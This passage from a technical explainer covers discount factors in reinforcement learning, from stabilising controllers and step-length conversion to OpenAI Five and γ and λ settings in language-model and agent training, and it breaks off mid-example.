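The staged method can also work on nonlinear machines. Perdomo and colleagues applied it to a nonlinear simulation of a cart and pole, and it found a stabilising controller within nine rounds in all 20 trials. When they used the widest range of starting states that worked reliably, the final controller could recover from somewhat further from equilibrium than a standard design based on a linear model.

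But discounting a nonlinear machine's costs is no longer equivalent to damping its motion. The algorithm therefore needs a simulator that can run a damped version of the machine, which may be impossible with the machine itself.

All of these methods use a low γ only temporarily, as do some deep-learning systems that raise γ during training. Perdomo and colleagues train the controller once more at γ = 1. Toso and colleagues stop as soon as γ reaches 1 and keep the last gain, because their rule for raising γ is designed to ensure that this gain already stabilises the real machine.

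### Noise and nonlinear machines

If random bumps disturb the machine at every step, the lean never settles at zero. The total undiscounted cost is infinite even for a good controller, so the engineer has to use a discount factor below 1 or minimize the average cost per step. In the linear problem, bumps that don't depend on the state or the correction add the same amount to the discounted cost from every state and don't change the optimal gain. The balancing machine's critical factor is therefore still 0.935.

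The damping argument also holds when the noise grows with the state or the correction, as *Computing stabilizing feedback gains for stochastic linear systems via policy iteration method* (2025) shows for linear systems in continuous time.

*Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves a weaker guarantee for nonlinear machines with noise. If γ is close enough to 1, the expected time to failure is long, and until failure the state keeps returning near the target with high probability. The paper illustrates this with an example from earlier work, a robot walking over randomly rough ground. The robot will eventually fall, but until then it keeps returning to particular walking postures.

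The result also holds for nearly optimal controllers, though they may not stay as close to the target. It assumes that small costs eventually imply a state near the target, and that the extra cost of starting further away stays limited as γ approaches 1. Under additional continuity conditions, it also holds when the model has small errors.

*Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems with Discount Factors* (2026) studies nonlinear problems with separate discount factors for the state and the control. It notes that discounting the control can lead to unbounded states. With this discounting, controls that grow over time can still have a finite cost.

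Even with a suitable γ, a learning algorithm may find the wrong solution. The equation for P has both a positive and a negative solution. At γ = 0.99, the positive solution gives the stable multiplier of 0.953, and the negative one gives an unstable multiplier of 1.060. You et al. show that the undiscounted equation for a linear machine with n state variables typically has at least C(2n, n) solutions, which is 184,756 for n = 10. Only one of these gives a stable controller, and with discounting, at most one does.

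They found that algorithms that only reduce the error in this equation can settle on an unstable solution. Their remedy is a neural network that can represent only positive value functions. For the balancing machine, this would rule out the negative solution. At γ = 0.9, however, the positive solution is also unstable, so the network would solve the equation correctly and still learn the controller that lets the machine run away.

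## The same discount factor at different clock speeds

The balancing machine's critical discount factor of 0.935 is specific to its step length. If the motor acted twice as often, the lean would grow less in each step, and the critical factor would move closer to 1. The effect of any per-step discount factor likewise depends on the step length. The table shows the time horizon that γ = 0.99 gives at different step lengths.

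| Length of a step | Effective horizon | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 5 milliseconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.34 seconds |
| 1 second | 1 minute 40 seconds | 69 seconds |
| 1 hour | 4.2 days | 2.9 days |
| 1 day | 100 days | 69 days |
| 1 year | 100 years | 69 years |

The first row is a real case. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone reviewed earlier studies of systems that people train by giving them rewards. Most of the studies used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9. One used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was 200 steps away and had a weight of 0.134. Knox and Stone therefore count this study as another case of heavy discounting.

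With daily steps, γ = 0.99 implies an interest rate of 1.01% a day, which compounds to about 3,800% a year, so a reward of 1 today is worth more than a reward of 39 a year from now.

### From a yearly rate to a factor per step

Now take the conversion in the other direction. Suppose a controller makes ten decisions a second and its designer wants an ordinary interest rate of 5% a year. A year contains 315,360,000 steps, so each step's share of the discounting is ln(1.05)/315,360,000. This gives

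1 − γ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or γ ≈ 0.99999999985. The effective horizon is about 6.5 billion steps, or 20 years.

Many learning programs can't represent this number because neural networks commonly run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ short of 1. If a number below 1 falls short of it by less than half that distance, the computer rounds it up to 1. The designer's gap is nearly 200 times too small to avoid this rounding, so the program runs with γ = 1.

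In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest discount factor below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴. At ten decisions a second, this factor gives an effective horizon of 19 days and an interest rate of about 15 billion per cent a year. This controller must therefore discount at least that steeply or not at all.

Storing γ as a 64-bit number solves only part of the problem. If the controller earns 1 unit per step, its discounted value is about 6.5 billion. Near that value, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 512 apart, so a network that outputs values in 32 bits can't represent the difference made by a single reward.

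Copying an economic rate into such a system can therefore go wrong in two ways. Using 0.95 at every step gives an effective horizon of two seconds. Converting the rate correctly to a per-step factor gives γ = 1 after rounding, and if an algorithm relies on discounting to keep its values finite, they may then grow without limit.

At an interest rate of 5% a year, a reward loses about 0.013% of its value in a day, so interest hardly affects decisions whose consequences appear within minutes or hours. If interest is the only reason to discount, the designer can treat the task as undiscounted and use average reward, or give the task a fixed end. A discount factor of 0.99 at ten decisions a second corresponds to a discount rate of over 300 million per cent a year, which no interest rate can justify, though it may still be a good factor for training.

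### Changing the step length

When an engineer changes the step length, the discount rate ρ should stay the same, so the new factor is

γ = e^(−ρΔt)

Raising the old factor to the power of the new step length divided by the old one gives the same answer as calculating ρ first. If a controller uses 0.99 at 10 steps a second and the engineer speeds it up to 50, the new factor is 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998. This keeps the effective horizon at about 10 seconds, whereas the old factor would shrink it to 2 seconds.

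Rewards may need to change too. A reward that builds up over time, such as 1 unit for each second a robot stays upright, has to be multiplied by the step length. A reward for a single event, such as reaching a charging point, stays as it is.

Mixing up the two kinds of reward can change the best policy. Suppose a robot earns 1 unit for every step it stays upright and 50 units for reaching the charger. At 10 steps a second, reaching the charger is worth as much as staying upright for 5 seconds, but at 50 steps a second it is worth only 1 second. The robot might then stop taking risks to reach the charger, although nobody meant to change its goal.

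The exponential rule follows from the assumption that an extra delay of a given length always removes the same fraction of a reward's weight, however long the wait has already been. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on rewards for robots that handle objects, sets out this assumption. If D(t) is the weight of a reward after a delay t, the assumption means that D(t + s) = D(t) × D(s). The only continuous solutions that never rise have the form e^(−λt), so the factor for a step of length h is e^(−λh). Hyperbolic discounting, described in the first section, breaks the assumption, so no single factor per step can reproduce it.

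Engineers often use a simpler version, γ = 1 − Δt/τ, where τ is the effective horizon in seconds. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) applies it to simulated legged robots that make between 3 and 20 decisions a second. With τ = 2 seconds, γ is 0.975 at the highest rate and 0.833 at the lowest. The two rules differ slightly when steps are long. A reward two seconds away keeps 36% of its weight at 20 decisions a second and 33% at 3, whereas the exponential rule would give 37% at both.

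*Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses the same formula for a simulated rotating detonation engine. In its main comparison of action periods, training worked better with the horizon fixed at 10 units of simulated time than with γ fixed. But according to the paper, shorter steps put more actions within the same horizon, which makes it harder to work out which of them led to a reward.

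Discounting by elapsed time can work worse than using a fixed discount factor per decision. In *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025), the elevator controller makes a decision whenever a passenger arrives. During the day, two passengers may arrive in the same tick of the simulation, but at night arrivals may be tens of thousands of ticks apart. The fixed factor led to higher rewards and shorter waits.

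The paper gives two reasons. First, clock-based discounting reduces the value of the next state to almost nothing over a long gap, which makes learning unstable. Second, the reward between two decisions hardly depends on the length of the gap, because little happens at night. The designers wanted short waits, so they used the discount factors in both schemes only for training. A much lower discount rate might also have prevented the instability. Keeping half the value across a gap of 10,000 ticks would require a factor of about 0.99993 per tick.

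### When the reward arrives

Even with the right conversion, the usual discounted sum doesn't quite match discounting in continuous time. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the mismatch to the first reward. A robot acts at the start of a step and receives the reward at the end, together with its next observation. But the usual sum discounts each reward as if it arrived at the start of its step, so the first reward gets a weight of 1.

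Their correction is to start discounting one step earlier. The first reward has a weight of γ^Δ, where γ is now the discount factor per second and Δ is the length of the first step in seconds. The second reward has a weight of γ raised to the sum of the first two step lengths, and so on.

For a constant reward, the correction makes little difference to accuracy. With a reward of 1 unit per second, γ = 0.25 per second and steps of 0.12 seconds, the true discounted total is 0.721. The usual sum gives 0.783, which is 8.5% too high, and the corrected sum gives 0.663, which is 8.1% too low. De Asis and Sutton also compared the two sums on millions of random signals, and the usual sum had the larger average error in every setting.

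If all steps have the same length, the correction multiplies every policy's value by the same number and doesn't affect which policy is best. The correction matters when step length varies, as it does on real robots with irregular communication. Suppose a connection fails for a second and the robot receives a reward when the connection returns. At γ = 0.25 per second, the usual sum gives this reward full weight, while the corrected sum gives it a quarter of that weight.

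De Asis and Sutton tested this on a simulated robot arm with γ = 0.25 per second and steps that averaged roughly 40, 80 or 120 milliseconds. Step lengths varied at random, and about 1% of steps lasted one second. With well-chosen settings, the corrected version never did worse than the usual one, and its advantage grew with the average step length. The test covered only one simple algorithm and one task. The correction has a much smaller effect than forgetting to convert γ, and its effect disappears as the discount factor per step approaches 1.

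### Why Q-learning breaks down

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019) prove in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* that ordinary Q-learning fails when steps are very short, even if the engineer converts γ correctly. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a for one step and then following the policy. An action that lasts for only a very short step changes almost nothing, so all the actions in a state have nearly the same Q.

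Suppose a good action earns 1 unit of reward per second and a bad one earns nothing, and neither affects the state. With a discount rate of 0.1 per second, always choosing the good action is worth about 10 units. Choosing the bad action for one step loses that step's reward.

| Length of a step | Discount factor γ | Loss from one bad action | Loss as a share of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.905 | 1 | 9.5% |
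| 0.1 seconds | 0.990 | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.9990 | 0.01 | 0.10% |
| 0.001 seconds | 0.99990 | 0.001 | 0.010% |

An estimation error of 0.5% is harmless in the first two rows but can reverse the ranking of the actions in the last two. In this example the share in the last column is exactly 1 − γ. Leaving γ at 0.99 keeps the difference between the actions detectable but shortens the system's horizon as the steps shrink. Converting γ preserves the horizon, though the difference becomes harder to detect. For the controller with an interest rate of 5% a year, one action would change the value by less than one part in six billion.

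Reward centering removes the part of the value that all states share. That would be enough in this example, which has only one state. In most tasks, states also differ in value, and those differences don't shrink with the step length, so they can still hide the effect of an action.

The remedy builds on work by Leemon Baird from 1994. Instead of learning Q directly, the system learns the value V of each state and a rescaled advantage for each action:

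A(s, a) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)]/Δt

In the example, the bad action has an advantage of about −1 per second at every step length. In the limit of very short steps, a system without random disturbances has

A(s, a) = reward rate + rate of change of V under action a − ρV(s)

This is 1 + 0 − 0.1 × 10 = 0 for the good action and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for the bad action.

Tallec and colleagues' algorithm, Deep Advantage Updating, uses one neural network for V and another for A. It subtracts the advantage of the best action from all the others, so that the best action always has an advantage of zero. Two other parts of the algorithm also depend on the step length:

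- The learning rates have to be proportional to the step length. If they shrink faster than that, the networks stop learning as the steps get shorter. If they shrink more slowly, the networks' parameters can grow without limit in an arbitrarily short time.
- Exploration has to last for a fixed amount of physical time. A common method takes a random action at a small fraction of steps, but at high speeds those actions cancel out. If a motor pushes left or right at random for one second, the typical net push is 32% of full strength with ten pushes and 3% with 1,000. Tallec and colleagues use noise that changes gradually, so a push in one direction lasts long enough to have an effect.

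They compared the algorithm with DDPG and DQN on five simulated control tasks, with steps between 0.5 and 50 milliseconds. All the methods used a discount factor of 0.8 per second, converted to match the step length, so short-sightedness can't explain the differences. On a pendulum and two walking robots, the new algorithm performed reasonably well at every step length. DDPG got worse with shorter steps on two of the robots and became more erratic on the pendulum.

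The results on the other two tasks were less clear. On the cart and pole, noise hid any pattern. On the Half-Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, the new algorithm's results also varied with the step length. Tallec and colleagues' proofs assume a smooth value function, but they suggest that the robot's several poor ways of moving, such as walking on its head, produce sudden jumps in it. Each result is an average of only five runs, and Tallec and colleagues didn't test algorithms such as PPO, which may be less sensitive to the step length.

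### Later work on short steps

Researchers are still trying to combine this remedy with the convenience of Q-learning. *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) uses the q-function, Jia and Zhou's extension of the rescaled advantage to systems with random disturbances. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) points out that a system using this approach has to learn two linked functions, whereas ordinary Q-learning learns only one and can do so from recordings of single steps. The paper looks for a single equation that works with such recordings and preserves the difference between actions.

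Shorter steps also bring γ closer to 1, which weakens the contraction guarantee of convergence from the first section. *PhiBE-Q-Learning* (2026) proves guarantees that don't weaken this way if the state follows a stochastic differential equation, a standard model of smooth motion with random disturbances.

*Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) addresses a similar problem with the reward that a system loses while it learns. Halving the step length doubles the number of decisions in an hour, so a bound on this loss that grows with the number of decisions can get worse without limit as the steps get shorter, even over a single hour. The paper looks for conditions that prevent this.

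Random actions are another source of error. Some continuous-time algorithms are based on the average effect of a policy's random choices, but a real machine must hold each choice for a whole step. *Accuracy of Discretely Sampled Stochastic Policies in Continuous-time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the resulting bias, which depends on how often the machine chooses. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Time and State* (2025) develops a method for learning policies that make no random choices.

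The simplest way to avoid very short steps is to make decisions less often than the hardware allows.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI took this approach with OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 in 2018 and 2019, and documented its discount factors unusually well. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes and runs at 30 frames a second. The system acted on every fourth frame, so it made 7.5 decisions a second and about 20,000 in a game.

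OpenAI (2018) reported in a June post that it had gradually raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during its latest training run. It gave the corresponding half-lives as 46 seconds and five minutes, which are consistent with the decision rate. For comparison, it said the longest half-life in the original PPO paper was half a second. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives a later factor of 1 − 1/6,300, or about 0.999841. The table also shows the half-life that 0.99, a common default, would have had at this speed.

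| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 13 seconds | 9 seconds | 4 × 10⁻⁸⁹ |
| 0.998 | 67 seconds | 46 seconds | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 0.9997 | 7.4 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 0.002 |
| 0.999841 | 14 minutes | 9.7 minutes | 0.04 |

If the system had acted on every frame with γ still at 0.9997, its half-life would have fallen from five minutes to 77 seconds. Keeping it at five minutes would have required a factor of 0.999925.

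Even the highest factor gave a win 45 minutes away only 4% of its full weight. OpenAI added rewards for intermediate achievements, such as collecting resources and killing opponents, so the system didn't have to learn from the final result alone. The system gave up short-term gains such as gold for control of the map, which the 2018 post describes as a sign of long-term planning.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the horizon more directly. They took a skilled version of the system, trained with an effective horizon of 180 seconds (γ = 0.9993), and resumed its training with horizons from 45 seconds to 12 minutes. They then measured each new version's win rate against the starting version. They plot the win rates without giving figures in the text, but longer horizons led to more wins, with smaller gains at the top of the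 range. One version continued at 180 seconds, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

This is good evidence that a low factor was holding the system back, though it comes from one game and an already skilled system. Berner and colleagues didn't expect a system trained from scratch to plan so far ahead, and they began their runs with shorter horizons.

The finished system beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting as wins the 3,140 games that human players abandoned. Without those games, it won 99.0%. These results reflect the whole system, including a very large amount of computing, and don't measure the effect of γ.

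After the match, Berner and colleagues trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final code. They raised its horizon from 3 minutes to 6 but didn't make the planned increase to 14. Rerun still won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had trained with the 14-minute horizon. They conclude that the increase from 6 minutes to 14 was not important in the end. Rerun also had the advantage of training while the game and code stayed the same, so the comparison doesn't rule out a small benefit from the longer horizon.

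## Language models that work through thousands of steps

OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a game. A language model can take almost as many steps on one mathematics problem, because it writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, for example, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) allowed about 16,000 tokens for a problem and its answer.

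Reinforcement learning can treat a language model's writing as an MDP. The state is the text so far, including the question, and the action is the next token. The next state is the same text with that token added, so the transition isn't random. The reward usually comes only at the end, when a program checks the final answer. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average undiscounted reward is the model's accuracy. Every answer ends, so the total reward stays finite even at γ = 1.

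### Tokens or turns

A model that uses tools works in turns. It writes a message, such as a search query or a piece of code. A tool then returns a result, and the model writes again. The designer can count either each token or each turn as a step. A turn usually contains many tokens, so the same γ discounts later rewards much more heavily when each token is a step.

Suppose a task takes 20 turns of 250 tokens each. A reward at the end keeps 82% of its value when discounted back to the start at γ = 0.99 per turn, but only 1.5 × 10⁻²² of its value at γ = 0.99 per token. The per-token factor would have to be 0.99^(1/250), or about 0.99996, to match the per-turn factor.

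Discounting can be applied per token or per turn. Converting between the two is like the earlier clock-speed conversion, except that the number of tokens in a turn depends on the model's output, so no fixed conversion makes them equivalent. Discounting per token rewards the model for writing less, while discounting per turn rewards it for using fewer turns but not for writing less in each.

### A short answer or an accurate one

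Suppose a model can give either a short answer that takes 500 tokens and is right 60% of the time, or a long one that takes 5,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ applies per token, the expected discounted rewards are 0.6γ⁵⁰⁰ and 0.9γ⁵⁰⁰⁰.

| Discount factor per token | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.364 | 0.006 |
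| 0.9999 | 0.571 | 0.546 |
| 0.99999 | 0.597 | 0.856 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.900 |

The long answer's reward is 1.5 times as large as the shorter answer's but comes 4,500 steps later. By the rule from the two-choice problem, the long answer scores higher only when γ⁴⁵⁰⁰ is above 2/3, so γ must be above about 0.99991. At γ = 0.999, even a one-token guess that is right 1% of the time scores higher than the long answer.

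The effect also depends on how the designer scores mistakes. Yuan and colleagues give a wrong answer −1 instead of 0. Under that scoring, the short answer averages 0.2 and the long one 0.8 before discounting, and the threshold drops to about 0.9997. But on a question the model gets right only 20% of the time at any length, the average reward is −0.6, and discounting shrinks that penalty more the later it arrives. At γ = 0.999, a 500-token answer would score −0.364 and a 5,000-token answer −0.004, so the model would gain by padding its answer. Yuan and colleagues avoid this because they don't discount.

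### Discounting on purpose

Long answers cost money and time, so some researchers use a discount to shorten them. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this need not reduce accuracy if γ is close enough to 1. Let p be a policy's accuracy and L the average length of its correct answers. For γ near 1, its discounted score is approximately

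p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

As γ approaches 1, the term with L shrinks towards zero, so any difference in accuracy eventually outweighs any difference in length. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct answers.

In the example above, the long answer is the Blackwell-optimal choice, and it would be even if the extra 4,500 tokens raised accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. A designer who would rather save those tokens has a different goal, and should include a penalty for using them in the evaluation.

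The proof needs a finite set of policies. A model in training chooses tokens at random, with probabilities that can vary continuously, so it has infinitely many possible policies. For testing, Ayoub and colleagues have the model always pick its most likely token, which leaves finitely many policies if answers have limited length. They also adapt Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound on the critical factor, but the bound depends on the number of states, and the states here include every text the model could write. In practice, they choose γ by lowering it until training accuracy begins to fall below that of the undiscounted model.

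Ayoub and colleagues discount only the reward for a correct answer, and only by the number of reasoning tokens, which tags in the text separate from the rest. Rewards for correct formatting keep their full weight, and the final answer isn't counted. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, fell by roughly 0.5% to 1%. The model sometimes left out tags that the checker needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. Ayoub and colleagues also penalise large changes from a recent copy of the model, because a model that shortens its answers too quickly can lose its ability to reason.

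The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same question. It gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on how that answer's reward compares with the others'. The next table shows results for two models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model and test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Average length without discounting (tokens) | Average length with discounting (tokens) |
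|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |

On four harder tests, the answers of two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, became 14% to 43% shorter. Accuracy rose in six of the eight comparisons and fell by 0.4 and 1.2 points in the other two. The rises are weak evidence that shorter reasoning is better. For example, Phi-4's gain of 5.3 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, amounts to fewer than two extra problems solved.

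These results support the theory, though Ayoub and colleagues chose each discounted model partly because its training accuracy was at least as high as it was without discounting. The answers were also short, with averages below 1,300 tokens.

The researchers varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K to see where accuracy starts to fall. Lower discount factors gave shorter answers and could reduce accuracy. The researchers plot these results but don't state the values of γ in the text, either for this test or for the models in the table.

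As a rough calculation, suppose the Qwen2.5 7B model could save its 48 tokens per answer only if its accuracy fell from 91% to 90%. At any γ below about 0.99977, the optimal policy would be the shorter, less accurate one. If answers were 5,000 tokens long and saving the same percentage of tokens lowered accuracy by the same one point, the threshold would be about 0.99999. A discount factor that is safe for school problems may therefore be too low for long reasoning.

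### A second setting that weakens the signal

A model can fail to learn long answers even at γ = 1, because many algorithms have another setting, λ (lambda), that also shrinks with distance. PPO, one of the algorithms in the robot experiments above, trains a second network to predict the final reward from the text so far. Call its prediction V. After each token, the algorithm calculates how much better or worse things look than expected:

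δ = reward + γV(next) − V(now)

The credit for a token then combines its own δ with those of later tokens:

credit = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

When γ and λ are both 1, the predictions in between cancel, leaving each token's credit equal to the final reward minus V(now). The final reward therefore affects every token's credit directly. When γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a δ 1,000 tokens later has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻²³, the same as a reward 1,000 steps away under γ = 0.95.

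Unlike a lower γ, a lower λ changes only how the algorithm estimates credit, not which policy is optimal. If the value function V were exact, the estimate would be right on average at any λ, because a token that ruined a proof would lower V immediately. A low λ reduces random variation in the estimates but makes them depend more on the accuracy of V.

V is often badly wrong early in training. The standard practice is to set λ to 0.95 and start V from a reward model, a network trained to score finished answers. Such a network tends to give incomplete answers low scores, so its predictions rise as the answer gets longer. This makes the δs positive and gives the earliest tokens the most undeserved credit. Yuan and colleagues found that the model then wrote much shorter answers and got worse at mathematics, even though they used γ = 1 and their checker did not score short answers higher.

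The usual way of training V makes the problem worse. With λ = 0.95, the targets for early tokens consist almost entirely of V's predictions at later tokens, so information about the final reward takes many updates to reach the early tokens.

Yuan and colleagues trained V on answers from a fixed model before the main training began. They also set λ = 1 for V, which makes the actual final reward its target at every token, and kept a lower λ for the language model. With an 8,000-token limit, these two changes raised accuracy on AIME problems from 5.6% to 41.9%, compared with 35.8% for GRPO.

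They then varied the language model's λ, with V's fixed at 1. Accuracy was 34.3% at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. So letting the final reward reach every token directly helps V but isn't always best for the language model. The version without separate λs also scored 29.4% and matched the λ = 1 version on three of the four reported measures. It may therefore have used 1 for both networks, in which case this comparison doesn't measure the damage 0.95 does to V.

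A second ByteDance paper gives clearer evidence on that point. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, make λ depend on the length of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × length)

This gives 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The full method was tested on AIME 2024, then tested again with each part removed in turn. The table shows the results for the parts that concern V and λ.

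| Version | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| Without early training of V | 11 |
| Without separate λs | 33 |
| Without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Full method | 60 |

The paper attributes the 27-point loss without separate λs to the exponential decay of the reward signal. The length-dependent λ matters less, perhaps because it doesn't carry the final reward all the way back either. It always keeps 1/(1 − λ) at 5% of the answer's length, so the last δ reaches the first token with a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The training signal for the language model's early tokens therefore still depends on V, which is useful there because it is trained on the undiminished reward.

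Other groups chose the simpler remedy of setting λ to 1 everywhere. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), PPO with λ = 0.95 did considerably worse than GRPO, but PPO with λ = 1 nearly matched it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, reports that the Open-Reasoner-Zero project found PPO stable with γ and λ set to 1. Another project, Logic-RL, found that PPO with these settings clearly outperformed GRPO.

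*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It describes PPO training with γ = 1 as stable when λ was below 1 and unstable when λ was exactly 1. But the stable runs used eight training problems and the unstable ones used different sets of four, so λ was not the only difference. Runs on so few problems are also weak evidence about large-scale training.

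### Agents that take many turns

Setting γ and λ below 1 is safer when each turn, rather than each token, counts as a step. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. With token steps, both γ and λ had to stay at 1, because even a tiny reduction left early tokens with almost no learning signal and training diverged. With turn steps, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 worked well.

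Turn steps also gave higher average rewards in all five of Li and colleagues' comparisons. The gains on WebShop were only 0.01 to 0.03, but on Sokoban the reward rose from 1.93 to 2.29 for a smaller model and from 2.90 to 3.74 for a larger one. They attribute the improvement partly to what V has to predict. The text grows by one token per step within a message, but a whole block of tool output arrives at once between messages, and a single network has trouble handling both.

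*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses both scales together, with one λ between turns and another between the tokens of a turn. On search tasks, giving every token in a turn the same credit beat ordinary token-level PPO on all six measures, and dividing the credit within each turn improved the results further. Lowering the λ between turns to 0.6 hurt performance.

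*Back to the Definition* (2026) reports results at five per-turn values of γ on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

| Discount factor per turn | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.9 | 96.1 | 79.2 |
| 0.95 | 96.4 | 78.1 |
| 0.97 | 96.9 | 80.5 |
| 0.99 | 96.9 | 81.0 |

Higher factors generally did better, but the differences are small, and the table doesn't include γ = 1.

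Discounting can also be useful when the best strategy for a task is the fastest one. In an experiment in *GEM* (2025), a model had to guess a number between 1 and 50 and learned after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. If a correct guess earns the same reward whenever it comes, training with γ = 1 doesn't favour finishing sooner. Lower per-turn factors led to fewer guesses and moved the model towards binary search, the best strategy, which halves the range each time and needs about 5.6 guesses.

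In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models on AppWorld, where an agent operates several simulated applications to carry out a request, such as changing one alarm and switching off the others. Such tasks can take dozens of operations. After each turn, a program checks how many parts of the request are complete, and the agent earns a reward for any progress.

Suppose the agent has to look up three things before it can change anything, and the lookups earn no reward themselves. At γ = 1, each lookup has the same return as the turn after it. At γ = 0.95, each lookup's return is 5% lower than the next turn's, so the first has only 86% of the return of the change it makes possible. At this discount factor, a reward for success 30 turns later is weighted at 21%.

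Ma and colleagues compared γ = 0.95 with γ = 1 for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Discounting shortened the agents' attempts but made them fail more of the hard tasks, and γ = 1 did better at all three sizes. This is the most direct evidence that an ordinary-looking discount factor can harm an agent that works over many turns, though it comes from one method and one environment.

They also blame γ for the poor results of a rival method, GiGPO, whose default factor is 0.95. Using the same progress rewards, the largest GiGPO model completed 57% of the standard test tasks, against 75% for GRPO, which received no progress rewards. GiGPO and GRPO differ in other ways, so that comparison alone doesn't show that γ was responsible.

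### What developers use

The table summarises the settings in these papers. A dash means that the method has no λ or that the paper's comparison of γ didn't depend on one fixed value.

| Source | Step | γ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Token | 1 | 1 for V, 0.95 to 0.99 for the language model |
| *VAPO* | Token | 1 | 1 for V, length-dependent for the language model |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero and Logic-RL | Token | 1 | 1 |
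| *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* | Reasoning token | Below 1, found by search | – |
| Li and colleagues | Turn | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| *Back to the Definition* | Turn | 0.99 did best | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Turn | 1 | – |
| GiGPO (default) | Turn | 0.95 | – |

Both ByteDance papers call γ = 1 common practice when training language models from feedback. GRPO in its usual form has the same effect, because it gives every token in an answer credit for the full final reward.

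Researchers differ more in how they discount across turns. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) adds a per-turn discount so that a turn's credit depends on how soon the reward follows. *GEM* notes that GRPO can't use this discount to encourage agents to finish in fewer turns, and that researchers who want efficient agents under GRPO have adjusted the maximum number of turns instead. Ayoub and colleagues apply discounting with GRPO by discounting the reward for each whole answer according to its length before GRPO compares it with the rewards for other answers.

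These methods all come from published research, and public documents do not show whether the most widely used systems follow the same practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed which discount factors they use to train their current commercial models, or whether they count tokens or turns as steps. ByteDance has released details of its research models, but Yuan and colleagues say only that the company's internal model uses their method and scored 74 on AIME.

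## Where a lower discount factor does better

Ma and colleagues' agents did best with no discounting, but some systems collect more reward when the training factor is well below the evaluation factor. This can happen when a system has too little data to estimate distant consequences, or when the reward misleads a system that looks far ahead.

Neither case justifies caring less about the future. In most of the experiments on scarce data, researchers score every policy at a single high evaluation factor, usually 0.99 or 1.

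### How errors grow with the horizon

Suppose an operator must choose between two machines. Machine A earns 1 unit per step and machine B earns 0.9. Both have a 1% chance of failing permanently at each step, so A is better at every discount factor. The operator doesn't know the failure rates and estimates them from 100 steps of records for each type of machine. By bad luck, the records show two failures for A and one for B. A 1% failure rate produces exactly two failures in 100 steps 18% of the time.

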